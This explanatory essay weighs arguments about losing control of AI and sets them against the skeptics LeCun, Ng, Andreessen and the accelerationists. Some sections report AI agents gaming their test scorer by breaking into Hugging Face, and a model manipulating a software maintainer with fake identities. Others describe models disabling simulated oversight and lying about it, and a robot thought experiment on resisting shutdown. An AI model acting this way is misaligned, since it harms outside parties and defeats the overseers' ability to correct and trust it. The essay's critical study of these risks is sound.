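# How Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Marc Andreessen and the effective accelerationists reject fears of losing control of AI

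## What the skeptics are answering, and who they are

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, search the web and carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Some of the scientists who laid the foundations of the field fear that people could lose control of such systems, and since 2023 the heads of several AI companies have publicly voiced similar fears. Other prominent people in the industry think this fear is mistaken and that acting on it will do more harm than AI will. The best known include the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, the investor Marc Andreessen, and the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022 and wants people to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as they can. Their reasons largely differ. LeCun expects machines to become more intelligent than people but stay under control, while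 the accelerationists welcome new forms of intelligence for their own sake.

### What losing control means

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system whose actions matter. Official definitions share this core but differ in how severe the loss must be. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks by Bengio and colleagues (2026), counts only cases where a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires only that people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). A system that escaped control for a weekend would arguably meet the European definition but not the stricter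 one. So someone who says that loss of control has already happened and someone who says that it never will may be using different definitions.

Misuse by people is a separate danger. When a fraudster clones a voice to empty a bank account, the software does what its user wants, and the problem is the user. The two dangers can overlap when someone deliberately releases a highly autonomous system, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts among the routes to loss of control. Bengio and colleagues suggest that people might do this out of malice, because they believe less human control would be a good thing, or because they are emotionally attached to the system. They also set aside a slower, passive kind of loss, in which societies rely on AI for so many decisions that humans lose control. The skeptics mainly dispute the active kind, in which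 a system itself undermines the people in charge of it.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even a permanent loss of control would not always lead to extinction or catastrophe. Humanity might survive in a dystopia, or at the margins of a world it no longer ran. A very low estimate of the risk of extinction, such as Ng's, therefore leaves open how likely these lesser outcomes are.

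### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about loss of control, and for having governments do something about it, rests on five premises:

1. Developers will build AI systems that capably pursue goals.
2. Training cannot yet guarantee that these are the goals the developers intended.
3. Most goals give a system reason to resist shutdown and gain resources.
4. A capable enough system could succeed.
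5. Regulating or slowing development would lower the risk at an acceptable cost.

Premise 1 describes what the industry is already trying to sell. The industry uses "agent" to mean an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by acting on computers or in the world. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of time agents can work on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The premise requires only that a system choose its actions because they bring some result closer, as a chess program does when it pursues checkmate. The system doesn't need consciousness, or desire in the human sense.

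Premise 2 is that nobody yet knows how to rule out misalignment, a gap between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it arises. Developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing the people who judged them, but no better at being correct. Or developers may reward the right thing and the system may still learn the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced identical behavior until then, so even perfect performance in training could not show which one the agent had learned. These small, artificial cases show that misalignment is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often it will happen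 in systems that people test far more thoroughly.

Premise 3 is the one that strikes newcomers as science fiction. Its technical name is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give a capable system the same intermediate aims. A hundred drivers leaving town for a hundred different places all want fuel in the tank and don't want the car towed, only because they couldn't reach their destinations otherwise. In the same way, a system that is booking flights or proving theorems cannot finish if someone switches it off, and it will often do better with more computing power or money.

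The driver in the example would still pull over for the police, because she cares about things besides arriving. Premise 3 is only that the system has a reason to keep going. Whether something else in the system outweighs that reason depends on how well its makers dealt with premise 2. Bengio and colleagues recount laboratory tests in which models that researchers told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. These results show that a model can treat oversight as an obstacle, but they are weaker evidence that it would do so under ordinary instructions.

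For premise 4 to hold, a system would have to hide what it is doing, plan over long periods and keep running while people try to stop it. It would also need opportunities, which depend on where people deploy it. A customer service chatbot has few, while a system with access to cloud computing could in principle copy itself. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues saw early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. In one laboratory study, researchers presented a model with what they said were its own code and weights (the numbers set during training), and it copied them to new servers. But models could not reliably get past an identity check to rent computing power. Part of that assessment was soon out of date. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, recalls that in July OpenAI's agents autonomously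 hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People were still in charge afterwards, so the episode does not meet the strict definition of loss of control.

Premise 5 is about policy, and a person can accept the other four and still reject it. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe a trade-off in which keeping AI out of critical settings may forfeit benefits, while letting it in may raise the risk if safeguards fail. Which risks and lost benefits are acceptable is partly a question of values. The EU's AI Act names loss of control among the risks of the most capable models, alongside cyberattacks and help with making weapons, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that the resulting obligations are already in force.

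Suppose someone thinks each of the first four premises is as likely as not, given the ones before it. Multiplying the four halves gives a one in sixteen chance, about 6 percent, that all four hold. That is a high chance for a danger of this size, so mild doubt about every premise does not defeat the argument. A skeptic needs to show that one premise is almost certainly false, or that the remedies in premise 5 would fail or be too burdensome.

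The list also depends on the assumption that losing control would be bad. LeCun, Ng and Andreessen do not dispute this, but the accelerationists partly do, so evidence about shutdown or hidden goals is less relevant to their position.

### The statement of May 2023

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised this worry in the last century, long before the present industry existed. It became a public quarrel in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In mid-May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license such systems.

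Then, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Altman signed it, as did the heads of two other leading AI developers, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, also signed. Leaders of Meta, where LeCun then worked, did not sign it.

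The list of names carried more weight than the sentence, which doesn't specify how AI might kill everyone. It could refer to a plague that a terrorist engineered with a chatbot's help or to a machine that nobody could switch off. It also proposes no law. The brevity was deliberate. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, went further in the press release and called for guardrails, new institutions and global action.

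The skeptics answered the warning and the proposals for licensing and pauses together. In June, LeCun told the BBC that the idea of AI escaping human control was "just preposterously ridiculous" (Mogg, *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*). Andreessen published the first of two essays on the subject that same month. Ng criticized licensing in October. He supported "thoughtful regulation" but opposed rules that would stunt development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. His post reached 150 million views, by Constantin's count, and within weeks both Ng and LeCun had restated their positions.

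### Four skeptics and the money on both sides

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and Forlini describes him as the only one of the three not deeply concerned about AI's risks. He left Meta in late 2025, after roughly twelve years as its chief AI scientist, and founded AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes the company as a $1.03 billion bet against large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots and most agents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* that he has also joined 224 Ventures, a fund with more than $100 million for young AI companies.

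Ng helped start Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. He also taught machine learning to Altman at Stanford. Few people have taught AI to more students, and he co-founded two companies that sell courses, Coursera and DeepLearning.AI. In 2018 he set up AI Fund, which builds and finances AI start-ups.

Andreessen made his name in the 1990s with the web browsers Mosaic and Netscape, and he speaks about AI as an investor rather than a researcher. He co-founded and runs Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large holdings in AI. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) argues that bad government policy is now the main threat to start-ups.

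The best-known founder of e/acc is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and posts as Beff Jezos. Another founder writes as Bayeslord. Verdon's company, Extropic, designs low-power chips for AI and says it aims to build "the ultimate physical substrate for intelligence" (Extropic, *Z1T*, 2026). In July 2026 it announced a $75 million letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce (Extropic, 2026).

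All of these people stand to gain if AI spreads quickly under light rules. The executives who warn about AI have at least as much at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), and strict rules could burden them or burden their smaller rivals more. Both camps also fund political groups. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) records that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that wants one federal law to override state AI rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which wants binding rules for the leading developers. OpenAI's leaders have supported both sides. Altman signed the 2023 statement, while the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman together gave $25 million to Leading the Future.

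Financial interests are thus a reason to check everyone's claims, but a poor guide to which are true. LeCun held his present view years before AMI Labs existed, though he then worked for Meta, which had its own interest in light regulation. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger, which is good evidence that he is sincere, though he could still be wrong.

All four reject premise 5 in some form, for different reasons and with different concessions.

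| Skeptic | Premises denied | What the skeptic concedes |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 3 above all; 2 for systems built to his own design; 5 for limits on research | Machines will surpass human intelligence |
| Ng | 4, at least where the outcome is extinction; 5 for licensing of the technology itself | Governments should regulate applications of AI |
| Andreessen | 3, since he holds that software has no motives of its own; 5 | Criminals will use AI |
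| e/acc founders | 5 above all, along with the assumption that human control must last | New forms of intelligence may arise, which they welcome |

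## Yann LeCun: intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate

LeCun argues that a wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. He also argues that LLMs cannot lead to superhuman AI, and that progress will be gradual enough for engineers to make AI safe, as they did with jet aircraft. He says developers can give future systems guardrails, which are built-in objectives that penalize unsafe actions whatever the task. However, these guardrails are part of a kind of system he is still trying to build. Most of today's agents are LLMs without such guardrails, so if LLMs prove more capable than he expects, his safety plan does not cover them.

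### A drive that came from evolution

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador traced the human impulse to dominate others to an evolved survival instinct. They argued that AI never evolved, so it has no such instinct, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive for domination "any more than horns do". LeCun added soon afterwards that orangutans are clever but live mostly alone and show no urge to dominate. In a later post, reported in The Decoder's *'Apex species': Humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he pointed out that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. He wrote that developers will design AI to be like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member".

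Stuart Russell replied on Facebook, in a thread that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He described a toy problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, and it has no built-in survival instinct or desire for power. A person nearby may switch the robot off, with probability *p*, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Pressing the button raises the probability of delivering the coffee from 1 − *p* to 1 and carries no penalty, so the best plan includes pressing it, however small *p* is.

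Zador answered that a real robot would risk retaliation if it attacked people, so attacking would hardly ever be its best plan. Russell said that this only changed the numbers in his problem. Russell was right that a machine can resist shutdown without any urge to dominate, and the evolution argument does not refute this. But Zador was right that whether a machine does resist depends on the penalty for resisting, which Russell had set at zero. Nobody in the thread estimated how often real situations resemble his toy problem.

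LeCun said that he understood the argument perfectly well, but that it would matter only in a "fantasy world" whose engineers could build a superintelligent machine but forget to give it safeguards. He also offered several fallbacks. He argued that the robot has no reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee. This holds for a task that ends, but another participant had already raised the case of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, which never finishes. LeCun added that people could physically attack a rogue machine, since even a virus can kill a far more intelligent human. He also said that a second machine built solely to neutralize the first would always win if it had similar computing power, because "specialized machines always beat general ones". He compared such machines to a police force with jurisdiction only over AI. Yoshua Bengio, who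 was moderating, cautioned that when researchers train one network to judge another, the judge tends to be biased.

### What language models lack

In a lecture on 1 April 2026, LeCun explained his doubts about LLMs by saying that AI systems fool people into thinking they are smart because they handle language well, but are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026)). He wants systems with a world model, a component that predicts how an imagined action would change the present state of the world. He said that almost no agents today can predict the results of their actions and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous", so even on his account, the weakness of LLMs is no reason to trust them as agents.

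At the same lecture he forecast that within five years, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. Nobody can settle that before 2031. His remark to Axios in May, reported in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning" already looks less accurate. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859, which he had found with Claude, the company's LLM. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks proofs line by line, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

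By then LeCun had already narrowed his claim. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that today's AI merely reproduces knowledge humanity has accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to the Korean report *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"* (Park, 2026). The exception fits the evidence, and the proof doesn't contradict his point about the physical world, since a system can settle a question about prime numbers and still be unable to work in a kitchen. But the danger would probably begin in software. An agent could break into other computers, or copy itself to them, if it were good at programming, even if it didn't understand how a cup falls off a table.

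### Gradual progress and the comparison with jets

LeCun also said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He argued that a machine with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and take over, because AI advances gradually and in many fields. He had made the same comparison in 2019, pointing out that early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts, and that engineers fixed these faults as they found them. He expected mistakes with AI too, but thought that nobody would build an existential threat by accident.

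LeCun's example of a corrected fault was Facebook, which had stopped choosing posts to maximize clicks once the bad effects showed. Russell thought the example proved the opposite, because the system reached billions of people for hours every day and its makers had still given it the wrong objective. Both readings fit the facts, since the company corrected its mistake but only after the system had run at enormous scale.

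So the comparison with jets depends on mistakes staying small enough to learn from. After an aircraft breaks up and kills the people aboard, engineers can inspect the rest of the fleet. Bengio worried in the same thread that as AI systems grow more powerful, they get better at exploiting flaws in their objectives and each flaw does more damage, leaving little time or warning to react.

Recent progress has been too fast to call gradual in the ordinary sense. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that people can solve, the best models scored under 1 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). This doesn't refute LeCun, because test scores can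 jump while practical usefulness grows more slowly. But it suggests that safety engineers may have months, rather than the years aircraft engineers had, to respond to a new ability.

### Guardrails and the coffee robot

LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) set out the design he now calls objective-driven AI. It has six modules, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, and four of them matter here. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the resulting states, and a cost module scores them. The actor then looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost and carries it out.

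In symbols, the system chooses the actions that minimize the sum of *T*(*s*) + *G*(*s*) over the predicted states *s*. *T* is the task cost, which is high until the task is done, and *G* is the guardrail cost, which is high when a state is unsafe. An LLM, by contrast, is trained on examples to show restraint, and LeCun said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune LLMs to avoid dangerous answers. His own design would calculate *G* for every plan, so the system could not ignore its guardrails when choosing what to do.

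In an invented example, a robot is fetching coffee when its owner is about to switch it off. If she does, there will be no coffee and the robot will lose 10 points. It could disable the switch first and still deliver the coffee, losing only 2 points for the extra effort. Without a guardrail, the robot disables the switch, so its makers add a penalty of 20 points for doing that.

| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
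|---|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Disable the switch, with no guardrail in place | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Disable the switch, with the guardrail in place | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Avoid shutdown in a way the guardrail fails to recognize | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With the guardrail in place, tampering with the switch has a total of 22 and accepting shutdown has a total of 10, so the robot accepts shutdown. LeCun is right that a simple extra term can remove the behavior Russell described. Any penalty above 8 would be enough. But suppose the robot can also tell its owner that someone is waiting at the front door, so that she walks away from the switch. If the guardrail penalizes only tampering, this plan's total is still 2, and the robot will choose it. Raising the penalty to 2,000 would not help, because the penalty doesn't apply to this plan. Because the robot searches for the plan with the lowest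 total, it will tend to find harmful plans that its makers did not penalize.

This is close to Steven Byrnes's main objection in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. In the 2022 paper, LeCun puts a system's basic drives in a fixed part of the cost module, the "intrinsic cost", and suggests that they could include pleasure at human joy and displeasure at human pain. He doesn't say how to compute them. Byrnes guesses that people would score video clips for signs of joy, praise and pain, and engineers would train a network on the scores and freeze it inside the machine. A machine that strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin, while they thanked it, might then get top marks, because the network would be judging scenes unlike any in its training. A second component, which estimates the future cost of plans, would face the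 same difficulty, and the machine's search for low-cost plans would tend to find the errors in both.

Byrnes also noticed that the paper's suggested drives include equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity. A machine that avoids running low on power has a reason to stop people from cutting off its supply, so the design would include something like the survival instinct that LeCun and Zador had said AI lacks. Developers could leave out hunger and pain, but Byrnes thinks the system may need curiosity to learn, and even a harmless aim such as designing a better solar cell would give it some reason to seek control. He had to guess at the method because the paper is a sketch, and he accepts that the design could lead to controllable AI if someone solves this problem.

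LeCun's general answer, from 2019, is that people have always had to correct bad objectives, by teaching children and writing laws, and that machines should be easier to correct because engineers can change their objectives directly. He wanted objectives that people could update whenever bad effects emerged, with a part that handlers could train. His 2022 paper is hard to reconcile with this because it closes the intrinsic cost to learning and outside modification, so that the system cannot drift into bad behavior. That would also stop people from patching a guardrail in a running machine. They could still switch the machine off and build a corrected one, unless it prevented them from doing so.

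Bengio suggested that the two sides might differ mostly in how much safety they demanded. He wrote that LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of fixing the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity's survival.

### The rogue agents of 2026

In 2019 LeCun also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Systems did what they had learned in training, he argued, and had "no way to spontaneously deviate" from it. In the summer of 2026 agents did deviate, on a large scale. LeCun told Forlini in an interview published on 1 October that these incidents were "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where companies test software.

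The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of an OpenAI test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

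Much of this supports LeCun. The isolation failed, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a customer of an outside cloud company had also left a system open to anyone on the internet. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, which gave them a strong incentive to cheat. They were trying to get a passing grade, and the findings include no sign that they wished to rule anyone. Greenblatt writes in his own summary that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with a survival instinct.

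But the agents were not doing what OpenAI had asked. According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, the standard test names one program and one weakness, and counts any other route as a failure. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. They already had a way to fake a pass, but feared that the scorer would check how they had got it. So hundreds of them attacked another company to get around a check that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put in place. They sought information, access and influence over their own grading because these were useful for passing a test, much as Russell's robot pressed its button so that it could fetch coffee. The pressure of the task did not lead every agent to join, since at least one judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

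The investigation covered only one week in July. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the investigators could not query the model behind most of the activity, an internal prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. A reader commenting on the report's LessWrong page wanted outsiders to have the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Investigators of that kind have contributed a good deal to aviation's safety record, and AI has no equivalent yet. The inquiry is also a small test of LeCun's idea of police machines. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable", and one agent described an act without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive.

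Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had its own incident when it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

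Here too the testers had made mistakes. They had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the model ran without the safeguards the company puts on its general releases. The tasks had no apparent solution, according to Cyber Daily. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI as conceding that its choices had enabled the behavior "to some degree". The testers had also assumed that models with alignment training didn't need an explicit instruction not to manipulate people. LeCun had said in 2019 that only the "unbelievably stupid" would build a powerful machine without safeguards, but here specialists in AI safety had overlooked what he would call a guardrail.

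A better sandbox would have protected the maintainer but not changed what the model was willing to do, so AISI reran the scenario in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. This finding fits LeCun's account least well, because it points to misalignment as well as poor containment. AISI treats the two as separate problems and, like LeCun, wants test environments that prevent harm however a model behaves.

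Anthropic's risk report claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. In an October review, METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. LeCun made a similar point in Seoul that month, when he said current AI was not smart enough to control humanity. But he is equally calm about machines far more intelligent than people because he trusts safety engineering, which METR considered a smaller reason for the low risk. If the risk is low mainly because models are limited, it will rise as they improve unless safety engineering improves too.

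## Andrew Ng: a tiny risk, inflated to shut out competitors

Andrew Ng says that the chance of AI wiping out humanity is vanishingly small, and that large companies exaggerate it because strict rules would protect them from competition. The two claims need different evidence, since a company can profit from a true warning. Ng's estimate of the risk depends on guesses that he calls debatable, and the lobbying record since 2023 only partly fits his accusation against the companies.

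### Regulating the blender and not the motor

Ng put both claims to American senators in late 2023, in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He argued that governments should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. He compared AI to the electric motor, which can go into a blender or a car. A regulator can list what might go wrong with either product, but can say little useful about the risks of motors in general. Horsepower doesn't show how dangerous a motor is either, because a weak motor can run machinery in a bioweapons lab. Ng thought the White House had recently made this mistake in an executive order that judged a model's risk by the amount of computation used to develop it.

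Ng does not oppose all regulation. He wanted rules for medical devices, lending software and self-driving cars, and he wanted the duties to grow with an application's reach, so that a company whose chatbot has 100 million users would have to disclose more than a research project with 100 testers. He also asked Congress to widen a bill on social media transparency to cover any company delivering content to a large audience. He pointed out that YouTube had for years tuned its recommendations to hold people's attention, and that even its employees were mostly unaware that this amplified hateful content.

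This works for harms that reach people through a product, but loss of control could begin before a product exists. Ng writes in his statement that a system still under test in a company's data center, with no end users, is technology, "essentially a piece of math". OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so they fit that description. Unlike a motor on a test bench, they could act outside the company during testing, yet by Ng's measure of reach they would have counted among the least risky systems in the world.

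Ng's complaint about computation has held up better. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested limits on computing power in September 2026 but by November preferred limits based on what a model can do, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). His reason differed from Ng's, though. He thought capability limits would reward companies for making models safer.

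### One in ten million

Ng told the senators that he saw no plausible path from AI to human extinction, and that most arguments for one amount to "it could happen". He wrote that he could not prove them wrong, just as he could not prove that Earth's radio signals won't attract murderous aliens. He added that people tend to overestimate the probability of vivid, unlikely disasters. So he proposed a Fermi estimate, which splits a question into steps and multiplies together a rough guess for each.

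| What would have to happen within 100 years | Ng's guess |
|---|---|
| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | 0.1% |
| Other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it | 1% |
| It gains the means, for example nuclear weapons | 1% |
| All three | 0.00001%, or 1 in 10 million |

At that rate, he calculated, AI would cause one extinction in about a billion years. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected 800 deaths per century. If the figure is roughly correct, Ng is right that licensing AI to prevent this would not be worthwhile. But he called the calculation hypothetical and meant it to illustrate a method. He wanted Congress to fund bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to make such estimates more rigorously. He said he still believed the risk of this scenario was vanishingly small.

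Multiplying the guesses is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If a leading system has adopted a goal that involves killing everyone, its makers' safety methods have failed. Rival companies use similar methods, so their systems look less reliable as guards too. In July 2026, hundreds of agents joined a single attack, a small example of systems failing together. A system that has got past all the others is also probably very capable, and so better at obtaining weapons. If this raises the second guess to 20 percent and the third to 10 percent, the answer becomes 1 in 50,000. These numbers are as invented as Ng's, but dropping the assumption that the steps are independent can raise the answer two-hundredfold.

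Later evidence has undermined Ng's first guess the most. He defended it partly by saying that advanced systems are already smart enough to know that people want them to obey laws and avoid harm. In AISI's simulations, however, Claude Mythos 5 often attacked even though it recognized the harm when asked. Those attacks still fall far short of a plan to kill everyone. But Ng's 0.1 percent estimate has to cover every leading system for a hundred years, and the simulations weaken one of his reasons for it.

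Ng's scenario is also narrow. In his example, somebody asks an AI to reduce carbon emissions and it decides the best way is to wipe out humans. The argument from instrumental convergence assumes only that an AI has an ordinary goal, not that it makes such a plan. Ng's figure covers only extinction. That makes it a fair reply to people who had talked about extinction, but it can't be read as a low estimate of the risk of losing control.

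Ng also pointed out that AI may help against pandemics and climate change. A full calculation would subtract the risks it reduces, but estimates of this kind usually omit them. Almost any such benefit would outweigh a danger of 1 in 10 million, but it would have to be enormous to outweigh a danger of a few percent.

### The same method, half a million times the answer

The researcher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), also multiplied a chain of guesses and arrived at about 5 percent by 2070. He used six steps:

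1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act very capably (65 percent).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. Building aligned ones is much harder than building misaligned ones that people would still want to use (40 percent).
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65 percent).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
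6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

His steps can be lined up roughly with Ng's.

| Stage | Ng | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's figure divided by Ng's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system goes badly wrong | 0.1% | 13.5% (steps 1 to 4) | 135 |
| Nobody stops it | 0.01% | 40% (step 5) | 4,000 |
| Overall, including Carlsmith's step 6 | 0.00001% | about 5% | about 500,000 |

The comparison is rough, because Carlsmith counts many kinds of power-seeking and does not require that anyone die. But most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the second stage, which is whether people and other machines could stop a rogue system. Combining Ng's 0.1 percent with Carlsmith's figures for the rest gives a risk of roughly 1 in 2,600, while combining Carlsmith's 13.5 percent with Ng's confidence that others would step in gives roughly 1 in 78,000. The incidents of 2026 provide little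 evidence about whether a rogue system could be stopped, because the agents were far weaker than the systems Carlsmith has in mind.

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his total to more than 10 percent. Changing only two of his steps, the third from 40 to 55 percent and the fifth from 40 to 60, would be enough to double his earlier figure. Long chains of steps can also make a risk look too small, since people hesitate to put any step near 100 percent and tend to forget other routes to the same outcome. Both estimates are more useful for finding where two people disagree than for setting policy.

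### The charge in its several versions

Ng's charge against the companies became famous through an interview with the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023. Business Insider reported it as a claim that Big Tech was "lying" about some AI risks, but did not quote Ng using that word. He said that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He was arguing against licensing requirements. A company that has spent billions on a model loses business when someone else gives a similar one away, and a costly license would keep many of those rivals out. In the Senate statement he accepted that some people who warn about AI are sincere, but he suspected non-profits of inventing "phantoms" to raise money and individuals of chasing speaker fees.

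He has kept to this view. In a letter to his newsletter readers, published in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), he wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors, and that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers to attract investors. In an August 2026 interview he blamed a "handful" of large labs, according to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026). In another letter, summarized in Blockchain.News' *Andrew Ng Warns of Anti-AI Messaging Tactics* (2026), he cited a British study in which talk of extinction moved people less than talk of AI warfare, job loss, environmental damage or child safety. This slightly weakens his charge, because talk of extinction would then be a poor way for a company to frighten the public into supporting strict rules, although it might work better on legislators.

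Marc Andreessen made the charge in its most general form in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He compared the AI debate to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought alcohol was destroying society, while bootleggers made fortunes selling it illegally. In AI, he argued, sincere believers in catastrophe are the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit from a government-approved cartel are the bootleggers. He said the bootleggers usually win, and gave the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, after which the banks that had been "too big to fail" grew much larger.

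Andreessen weakened the distinction by adding that anyone with a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too. The writer Alan Jacobs, in notes on the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen gave as support and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of AI as well as some concerns. Readers who applied Andreessen's test would also have to discount his views, because his firm invests in AI.

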